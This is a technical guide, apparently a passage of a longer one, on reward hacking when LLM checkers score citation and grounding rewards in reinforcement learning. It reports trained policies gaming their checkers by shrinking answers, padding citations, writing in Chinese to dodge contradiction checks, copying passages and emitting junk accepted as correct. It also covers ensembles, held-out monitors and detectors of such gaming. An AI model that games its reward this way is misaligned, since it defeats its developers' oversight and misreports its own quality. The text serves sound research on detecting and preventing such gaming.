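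A judge model's accuracy can be misleading, as FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which models answer from a supplied document, shows. When its designers replaced the judge models in 2025, they tested candidates on 320 answers that people had labelled as grounded or not grounded in the document. These counts are calculated from the percentages in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

| Judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded answers rejected (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) |
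|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary judge that approves everything | 78.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate candidate, but it approved 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. Used as a checker in training, it would reward the policy for most of its unsupported answers. The designers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had the best macro-F1, although both were less accurate than a judge that approves everything. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, so the rarer kind counts equally.

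Separate error rates are more useful than accuracy, but they are measured on a fixed set of answers, whereas during training the checker has to judge whatever the policy writes.

### Four checkers in a medical study

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature and answer health questions. They trained the same model with four different checkers, each of which labels claims as entailed by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them, or neutral.

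- The log-probability checker uses Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, and reads the verdict from the probabilities the model gives to the three labels. It treats each sentence as a claim.
- The local classifier is PubMedBERT, a model with only 110 million parameters, fine-tuned on clinical NLI data.
- The hybrid checker uses GPT-4o-mini to split the answer into claims and Meditron to judge them.
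- The GPT checker uses GPT-4o-mini for both steps, with a prompt that discourages neutral verdicts.

The reward multiplies a base score by a factor that depends on the checker:

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1+\phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

$K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the checker's confidence in its verdict on claim $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. Ji and colleagues keep $\phi$ between −1 and 1. $P$ is a penalty of 0.5 for an answer without the required tags or 0.3 for one under 50 characters.

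If the lighthouse answer has three entailed claims and a neutral one about the gallery, all with full confidence, $\phi$ is 0.75 and the base score rises by 75%. An answer with only the sentence about 1871 would get double its base score. Multiplying the base score in this way should protect correctness.

In practice, the base score gives little protection. It combines an exact match with the reference answer (weight 0.58), word overlap measured by F1 (0.25) and length (0.17). The reference answers in the tests are more than 500 characters long, so an exact match is very unlikely. An answer with a typical F1 of 0.2 gets 0.05 for overlap, but any answer of at least 80 characters gets the full 0.17 for length. A short, vague answer can therefore get most of the base score that a typical answer gets, and still double it with a high score from the checker.

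The table gives averages over four sets of medical questions, one of which came from the same sources as the training data. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference answer.

| Checker used in training | BERTScore | F1 | Supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.538 | 0.191 | – |
| Log-probability | 0.599 | 0.197 | 80.1 |
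| Local classifier | 0.600 | 0.215 | 54.0 |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.186 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.184 | 86.1 |

The log-probability checker labelled over 97% of claims neutral. This is called checker collapse, where $\phi$ stays near 0 for every answer, so the reward contains no information about support. The 80.1% in the table comes from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the finished model's answers, while the log-probability checker's verdicts gave 0%.

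An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because a distilled version of Meditron had reached 81.2% on NLI, close to the classifier's 84.1% on its own test set. Part of the fault may have been outside the checker, because the system cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, often only a sentence or two. When Ji and colleagues raised the limit to 768 tokens, the share of supported claims rose from 0% to 35.7%. However, they also list a trained checkpoint that still had 0% with this fix, so the size of the effect is unclear.

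Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate approval rate trains better answers than a strong one, but the evidence is weak. The classifier and GPT-4o-mini runs differ by only 0.009 in BERTScore, with one training run per setting, and Ji and colleagues accept that the difference could be noise. The run with the collapsed checker scored as well as the classifier run, even though the collapsed checker gave no signal. A similar run that kept the checking step but gave the verdicts no weight had a BERTScore of 0.576, which differs from the collapsed checker's score by 0.023. The checker contributed practically nothing to the reward in either of these two runs, yet their scores differ by more than twice the gap between the classifier and GPT-4o-mini.

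The ranking also depends on the weight of the checker's term, $\phi$. When Ji and colleagues halved $\phi$, GPT-4o-mini led to a higher score than the classifier, 0.547 compared with 0.531. When they doubled it, the scores were 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.545 with the classifier. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the collapsed checker led to a score of 0.597, compared with 0.521 for the classifier.

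The support figures are hard to compare too. GPT-4o-mini measured support and also supplied the reward in one of the runs, which could favour that run. Ji and colleagues describe the 54.0% inconsistently. In some places they treat it as the classifier's own approval rate, but in their limitations section they say that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rates. If GPT-4o-mini did compute it, the policy trained with the classifier made claims with less support than the policy with a collapsed checker did.

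The same classifier's reported support rate was 54.0% when the policy was Qwen2.5-7B and 85.3% when it was Qwen3-4B. A developer therefore can't judge the strength of a checker's signal from someone else's run. Before training, the developer should run the checker on several of the policy's answers to each question and see how much the scores differ within each group. GRPO learns from these differences, so it has little to learn from a checker that approves every answer or none.

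### One shortcut after another

The model learned a series of shortcuts when trained with GPT-4o-mini as the checker. Its average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims gives the checker fewer chances to find a contradiction. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes," and the checker approved the one claim it found.

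Ji and colleagues then changed the reward or the setup each time a shortcut appeared.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty for short or badly formatted answers | Length rose to 216 characters, but 98% of answers came without a search |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of answers followed a search, but length fell to 141 characters |
| Budgets for searches, checks and turns, set by the difficulty of the question | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
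| Instruction to answer in English | The Chinese answers stopped |

Ji and colleagues attribute the Chinese answers to the checker's English prompt, which made the checker less likely to find contradictions in Chinese text. Qwen models learn a lot of Chinese before this training, so the policy could already write in Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B didn't switch languages, but only half of its outputs kept the required format under the same checker.

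With all four changes, the model reached a BERTScore of 0.601, and the checker approved every claim. Training with the classifier gave about the same answer quality without any of the changes.

Ji and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the strength of the checker, and the run with the classifier did stay stable. But Qwen3-4B didn't develop the shortcuts even though the classifier approved 85.3% of its claims, so a high approval rate isn't enough to cause them. GPT-4o-mini also split answers into claims differently and had a prompt that discouraged neutral verdicts, and either difference could have contributed.

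Most of these shortcuts were possible because the original reward didn't require a search or a full answer. A better checker would have helped only with the Chinese answers. Preventing the others required adding a coverage term to the reward and requiring that claims be supported by passages the model had retrieved.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether a developer can predict such problems from the checker alone. The task used access rules, which allow or block an action depending on ten features such as the user's role, because a program could then compute the true score of every answer. The program went through all 124,416 combinations of feature values and worked out which features decided each case. The 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it.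 This differs from citing documents, but it allows the same trick of citing more than necessary.

Before training, they wrote explanations of known quality and used them to measure each checker's selection error. This is the share of pairs in which the checker prefers the worse explanation, with a tie counted as half. They also recorded whether each checker's scores were too high or too low on average. The true score before reinforcement learning was 0.731.

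| Checker used in training | Selection error | Final score by this checker | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Did the explanation cite the features that mattered? | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The checkers in the second and third rows do not penalize surplus citations, and the policy learned to add them. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had decided the case. A reward for citation recall alone has the same weakness.

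The last checker failed differently. Almost every attempt stated the right decision, so the checker gave all attempts in a group the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A selection error near 0.5 can be a sign of this problem, since it means the checker ranks explanations no better than chance. Some other flawed checkers did no harm because they usually ranked the explanations correctly. One of these used a language model to identify which features the explanation cited.

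When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the second checker in the table lowered the true score relative to exact rewards in all 10 comparisons, clearly in seven. The size of the drop varied too much to predict, so the method should be better for rejecting a checker than for estimating how much harm it would do. To apply it to citations, a developer can have each checker separately score the honest and gamed answers written to test the whole reward.

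Selection error doesn't take into account how often the policy writes each kind of bad answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using only the verdict of a checker that compared each answer with a reference. Some checkers accept junk, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For 14 such tricks, Lyu and colleagues computed

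$$\text{exposure} = P(\text{the policy writes it}) \times P(\text{the checker accepts it})$$

Suppose 40 in 1,000 answers from an untrained policy contain a vague claim with a citation, and the checker wrongly accepts 20% of these claims. Another five contain a false claim that shares a date with its source, and the checker accepts 80% of those. The policy is rewarded for eight vague claims and four false claims, so it will probably learn to be vague first.

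In each of the 12 main runs where the policy learned a trick, the first trick it learned had the highest exposure, but in only six did that trick also have the highest acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues used AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, to measure how well each quantity separated the tricks that policies learned from those they didn't. Exposure scored 0.974, the acceptance rate alone 0.937 and the checker's accuracy 0.379. In one comparison on hard problems, policies exploited a checker with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate checker accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

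The tricks were so rare in the original model (19 in about 175,000 responses) that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. Without this step, the policy learned none of them within 300 training steps. Short answers and extra citations are much more common, so a policy trained on citations would probably learn them without added examples. Exposure also predicts only which trick appears first. In several runs, another trick that the checker accepted more often appeared later.

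All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where few honest attempts succeed, so a trick that the checker accepts gets a large advantage under GRPO. The developer of a citation reward should therefore measure exposure to such tricks on questions that the documents barely answer.

Accuracy still matters when the difference between checkers is large. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong checker agreed with their panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for their weak one, and it gave far fewer wrong credits.

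A developer also can't tell from the training logs alone which errors the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer. If the checker gives the same verdicts in a case where everything it accepts is correct and a case where some of it is wrong, the rewards, gradients and policy updates will be identical, so no analysis of these records could tell the two cases apart. Someone has to supply information about correctness from outside. The proof doesn't rule out useful warning signs, such as a sudden fall in response length, but the developer needs outside information to know that such a fall is bad.

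### Combining several checkers

If one checker has exploitable errors, a developer can use an ensemble, in which several checkers check the same claim. The reward then depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. If three checkers give a claim support scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.67, the median is 0.9 and the minimum is 0.2. With yes-or-no verdicts, the median amounts to a majority vote and the minimum requires a yes from every checker.

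Averaging the checkers' scores still rewards a claim that only one checker wrongly accepts, and under GRPO even a third of the full reward can reinforce it. Taking the minimum score avoids this but lets any single checker reject a claim, so an ensemble that included the log-probability checker from the medical study would reject almost everything.

The table compares rules for combining yes-or-no verdicts from checkers that each wrongly accept 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 5% of supported ones. In the middle column, every checker wrongly accepts the same 8% of unsupported claims, as part of that 10%. The other two columns assume independent errors.

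| Rule for accepting a claim | Wrongly accepted, independent errors | Wrongly accepted, mostly shared errors | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts it | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two accept it | 1% | 8% | 9.8% |
| At least two of three accept it | 2.8% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| All three accept it | 0.1% | 8% | 14.3% |

Requiring two checkers to agree removes nine tenths of the wrong acceptances if their errors are independent, but only a fifth if the errors are mostly shared, in which case a third checker hardly helps. The policy will also tend to move towards claims that all the checkers wrongly accept, because those still earn the reward.

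Requiring two checkers to agree also increases wrong rejections, unless both checkers wrongly reject the same claims. Two checkers that each reject 5% of good claims together reject up to 10%. If a gate requires every claim to pass, an answer with twenty good claims passes 36% of the time with one such checker and 13% of the time with two that must agree. For long answers, a majority vote of three checkers usually works better, because it reduces both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections when the checkers' errors are independent.

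Real checkers can be much worse than these. On the 320 labelled answers from FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted 51% of ungrounded answers and GPT-5 accepted 32%. Requiring both checkers to accept an answer would let through about 17% of ungrounded answers if their errors were independent, but as many as 32% if Flash also accepted every ungrounded answer that GPT-5 did. It would also reject at least 27% of grounded answers, and about 39% if the two checkers' wrong rejections were independent.

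Other rules give one checker more weight than the rest. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which evaluates whether documents support a model's claims, gives its three judges weights of 6, 3 and 2, and accepts a claim only if at least two judges find it supported and together hold more than half the total weight. The two lighter judges together have 5 of the 11 points, so no claim passes without the heaviest judge. With the error rates in the table, this rule would wrongly accept 1.9% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 5.2% of supported ones, if errors were independent. The rule makes sense if the heaviest judge is clearly the best. So far it has been used for evaluation, not as a training reward.

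### Ensembles and shared errors

Two 2023 studies tested ensembles in training and reached different conclusions. Both used reward models (small networks trained on preference or NLI data to score answers) rather than the prompted language models many developers use today.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the mean, the minimum and a rule that subtracts a penalty when the members disagree:

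$$R = \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_5) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judgment, both to label the training data and to score the trained policies. They deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data. When they used the ensemble to pick the best of many sampled answers, taking the minimum of its scores or penalising their variance kept the true score from falling as the number of samples grew. Taking the mean did not prevent the fall when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final score.

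These conditions suited an ensemble because the mislabelling was random and gave the members no consistent pattern to learn. The mislabelling by Pang and colleagues did have such a pattern, since it affected Sudoku grids ending in 7.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data and included a task closer to citation support. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed about answers that one of them had helped select, and models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

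Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better. On one summarisation task, summaries selected by a single reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining. Averaging the members' scores did about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse, contrary to what the results of Coste and colleagues suggest.

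In the task closest to citation support, an NLI model rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source article. Ensembles brought only small gains, and varying the pretraining had little effect. With each of the five members, and with the ensemble, training quickly made the summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. In the lighthouse example, the policy would drop "1871" and "34 metres" and write that the tower is old and tall.

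Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about text similar to their training data, but that the policy shifts to unfamiliar text on which all the members make the same mistake. The summaries show another limit, because a short, vague summary is often consistent with its article, so the members may have agreed because they were right. If the reward measures only consistency, adding checkers can't stop such summaries from scoring well.

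Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers instead of training three separate models, which reduced gaming compared with a single output. The overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes another comparison, in which ensemble members with their own small sets of added parameters resisted gaming better than members with only their own output layers. Saving compute matters because the calls to DR Tulu's single citation checker were enough to slow its training. But the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members that share most of their parameters are likely to share errors.

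Checkers built on language models from different companies may share fewer errors than checkers that differ only in random seed, but the models still learn from much of the same web text. A developer can measure the overlap by collecting unsupported claims that the first checker accepts and counting how many the second also accepts. If the second accepts 80% of them, it adds little protection, however accurate it is overall.

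### Adding a different kind of check

A second checker can help more if it tests for something different from the first. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated apps, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which caused the judge model to accept them by mistake. The developers added a general check of style, and the exploit stopped. For a citation reward, a simple program could reject text in the wrong language, stray code or an answer written without a search before the text reaches the support checker. Such rules only catch tricks the developer has thought of.

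Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced a benchmark that assesses usefulness as well as grounding. Its original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models can favour answers from their own family, and using judges from different companies limits this bias. The current version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs grounding, and the benchmark averages their scores instead of requiring them to agree.

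The judges also decide whether the answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even when fully grounded. For example, if the request is for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, an answer that says it is clean and renewable but has some challenges counts as inaccurate. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that in the first version, this rule lowered models' scores by 1–5% and slightly changed their order.

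Those models hadn't trained against the benchmark, so the small effect is weak evidence about training, where vague answers would become more common if they were rewarded. As part of a reward, the rule would act as a gate on usefulness and, if the judges applied it strictly, block the one-sentence answers from the medical study. It would not reward the policy for doing more than passing, so a coverage term would still be necessary. If a developer can use only two checkers, using one to check support and the other to check whether the answer addresses the request will probably prevent more gaming than using both to check support.

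## Keeping other checkers out of training to detect gaming

A developer can't tell from the training reward alone whether the policy is improving or exploiting the checker. A held-out checker can help, because it scores the results but never supplies the training reward. Chen and colleagues trained with one judge and evaluated the finished models with another. A developer who also runs the held-out checker during training may be able to stop before the answers get worse.

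### Comparing two scores during training

The developer picks a held-out checker from a different model family than the training checker and fixes its model version, prompt, and threshold for accepting a claim. The developer also fixes a set of questions that the policy never trains on. Every 25 or 50 steps, the latest saved version of the policy answers these questions, and both checkers score the answers. They should judge the same list of claims, since checkers that split an answer into different claims can disagree without either being wrong.

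Suppose the training checker's average support score is 0.70 at the start, 0.80 at step 100 and 0.90 at step 200, while the held-out checker's is 0.62, 0.71 and 0.70. Up to step 100, both scores rise by about the same amount, so the improvement is probably real. After that, only the training score rises, so the developer should pause the run and read the answers that the training checker accepts and the held-out checker rejects. A single small dip proves little, because with 300 questions and a standard deviation of 0.25 between questions, each average has a standard error of about 0.014.

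Some checkers are more lenient than others, so the gap of 0.08 at the start is not a sign of gaming. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page, many with deliberate errors. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same F1 for deciding whether the page supports the claim (0.710 and 0.708), but the published figures imply that Haiku accepted about 11% of the unsupported citations and GPT-5-mini only about 5%. The developer should therefore watch how far each score has moved since the start, not the difference between them. Amatya and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with a second judge, which graded one benchmark more leniently, but the large drops in accuracy remained.

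A checker from a different model family may still judge close cases poorly. Leung and colleagues used six models to help label their data. Where the six disagreed about support, none of them matched the human reviewer's verdict more than 67% of the time.

The developer has to freeze the documents too. Naboulsi's web-searching judge began failing to confirm works that exist, which shifted its standards. With a fault like that, a held-out checker's scores would fall even if the policy hadn't changed. Storing the passages prevents this. Rescoring some of the earliest answers late in training will show whether the checker's standards have shifted.

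### Measuring how much new credit is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used this method in their study of rubric rewards (not citation rewards) for medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the weak training checker and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The training checker and the panel used the same rubrics and grading prompt, so any difference between their scores came from the checkers.

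An average score mixes what the policy has just learned with what it could already do. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also looked only at new credit. Of the criteria that the training checker has begun to credit since the last saved version, they asked what share the whole panel rejects. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training checker credits the criterion at step $t$ but did not at the previous saved version. $J_k(t)$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

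Suppose the rubric for the Harwick lighthouse has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel models that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the opening year | 4 | yes | yes | 3 |
| Describes the tower's material and height | 3 | no | yes | 3 |
| Dates the change to an electric lamp | 2 | no | yes | 1 |
| Explains why the last keeper left | 5 | no | yes | 0 |

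The opening year is excluded because it is not new. The other three criteria have a total weight of 10. The last, with a weight of 5, is the only one that all three models reject, so the rate is 5/10, or 50%. Two models reject the lamp, but it doesn't count as an error because the third does not. With a majority vote, the rate would be 70%.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the rate on 300 test questions in each field, every 25 steps. With the weak checker, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the strong checker, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine with the weak checker and rose by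 about 25 points.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed the decline. The grader was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training checker nor on the panel. The table gives the HealthBench scores for both medical runs and, for the weak-checker run, the panel's score on the original test questions.

| Step | HealthBench, weak checker | HealthBench, strong checker | Panel score, weak checker |
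|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 | 0.379 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

With the weak checker, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their scores give 19%). The training reward kept rising to the end. The model at step 450 was still better than the untrained one on both measures, so gaming the weak checker wasted much of the training but did not cancel all of the benefit.

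### What a panel of models can miss

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because one lenient vote removes a case from the count. This holds as long as the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. GPT-5.4 may share some errors with the two training checkers, since all three come from OpenAI, and every shared error lowers the measured rate.

The weak and strong training checkers also made a similar mix of errors (partial matches, unstated content and loose topic matches), and the mix barely changed during training. The most common error, 33% of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one of two joint requirements. GPT-5.4 described each failure and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so the categories may partly reflect how those models explain mistakes. Still, a held-out checker is likely to have the same weaknesses. In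 a citation run, a sentence with two facts and a source for only one could pass both the training checker and the held-out checker, and the gap between their scores would not grow.

The steady 15–28% for the strong checker may also overstate its errors. A criterion counts as new each time it regains lost credit, so verdicts that flip at random between saved versions raise the rate even if the policy has learned nothing. The strong checker also agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel may have been wrong in some of these cases. The steep rise under the weak checker is harder to explain by random flips or panel errors.

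### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside checker. For each question, the policy writes ten answers with the rubric in its prompt. The developer then computes how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric and without it:

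$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If an answer averages −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it, $\Delta$ rises towards 0. If $\Delta$ stops rising, the policy is no longer making this progress, even if the training reward is still going up.

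In all four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during most of training will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. $\Delta$ always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or just before the last saved version. With the weak medical checker and three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100. Stopping at the peak of the training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points, so using $\Delta$ was only a small improvement.

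The method depends on the policy writing good answers when it is shown the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel, which gave answers written with the rubric an average score of 0.81 in the medical run, compared with less than 0.38 for the same policy without it. A citation reward usually has no rubric for each question, so the developer could instead show the policy a general instruction, such as "support every claim with a cited passage and cover the whole question", but this is untested. If the policy responded to that instruction by copying passages, a rising $\Delta$ would mean that it was learning to copy.

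### When a better checker still prefers the worse answer

A held-out checker that uses the same rubric as the training checker can only reveal errors in applying it. Comparing answers without the rubric can expose faults in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

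| Quality, rated without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting probably caused the decline. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about faults it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They didn't train with a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline would disappear.

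The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral either. Their prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This favours the untrained model's style, so the size of their preference for that model depends partly on the prompt. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the judges chose the untrained model 57% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 82% on the original questions.

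A better checker cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but it could not add criteria that the rubric lacked. Arunkumar and colleagues measured a similar fault and found that removing a single access rule from a checker changed about 10% of all decisions. No audit could have found this without the complete rules, and a second checker with the same incomplete rules would have agreed with the first.

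The developer therefore needs two kinds of held-out score, one from a checker with the same criteria as the training checker and one from a judge that is given only the question, the documents and the answer.

| Training score | Held-out checker, same criteria | Judge without the criteria | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | rises | The answers are improving |
| rises | flat or falls | flat or falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the training checker |
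| rises | rises | falls | The criteria leave out something important |

### A reward for source support

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, come close to running this test on a citation reward. Their models answer from supplied passages, and the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. The answers contain no citation markers, so the experiments don't cover claims cited to the wrong source.

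Training Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO raised the reward on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. But the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. The answers also contained fewer of the correct short answers, and the score for this fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

A second support checker would probably have missed this copying, because copied sentences are usually supported. Two held-out checkers found errors less often in copied sentences than in sentences the models wrote themselves. Human annotators marked 1.9% of copied sentences as unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. The flaw is in what the reward targets, and it can be detected by measuring the share of copied text, answer length and correctness, and by comparing whole answers.

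Pham and colleagues then tested several repairs, including a KL penalty, a penalty for copying, and a method they call Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes what earns the reward. Under ASC, a sentence earns credit only if at least half of its words are outside copied runs of five or more words, the passages support it, and the checker would not accept it from the question alone. The last condition excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released." ASC also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer.

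The table shows averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five datasets. Gemma-4-31B, a held-out judge from another model family, measured the error rate of the model's own sentences. A smaller held-out checker counted the supported sentences.

| Reward | Errors in own sentences (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Refusals (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5 | 97 |
| Support, with KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 23 | 83 |
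| Support, with copying penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 80 | 29 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 109 |

A developer who looked only at the held-out error rate would choose the copying penalty, which produced a model that refuses four questions in five. Counting the supported sentences per answer prevents this mistake because the count falls when the model writes less. Across all four models and five datasets, two judges of whole answers also preferred the untrained model to both penalised versions, although the training reward had risen in each case. They rated ASC about equal to the untrained model.

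ASC gives no credit for refusing, so the models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases, Gemma preferred the untrained model's refusals. The copying test only compares words, so a close paraphrase passes. Each penalty had only one training run per model. Still, the experiments show that the held-out measures for a citation reward must include some that don't depend on support.

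### Finding the start of gaming in training logs

Even with a held-out score, it is hard to say exactly when gaming began, because real checkers have many faults at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created gaming on purpose in a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only for a chosen habit, such as self-praise or a particular phrase, and adds 0.5 to the reward whenever it finds that habit. The policy, Qwen3-4B, is trained only on the total reward. Because Wang and colleagues record the rubric score separately, they can see when the total rises but the rubric score does not.

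Wang and colleagues tried four habits on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The policy learned the habit in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the habit may have been too rare for the policy to find in the time available. They placed the start of gaming at the step where the average bonus had reached one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers showing the habit had reached another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

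They then tested whether a detector could find this step from the training logs, which contained the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the separate rubric scores. Their detector, RHDA, is a language model with tools for reading answers, computing statistics and tracking hypotheses. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

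| Dataset and habit | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) | RHDA | Claude Code (Sonnet) | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | 68 | missed |
| HealthBench, set phrase | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | 93 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | 446 | missed |
| VerInstruct, set word | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 218 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 437 | 283 |
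| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 463 | 332 |

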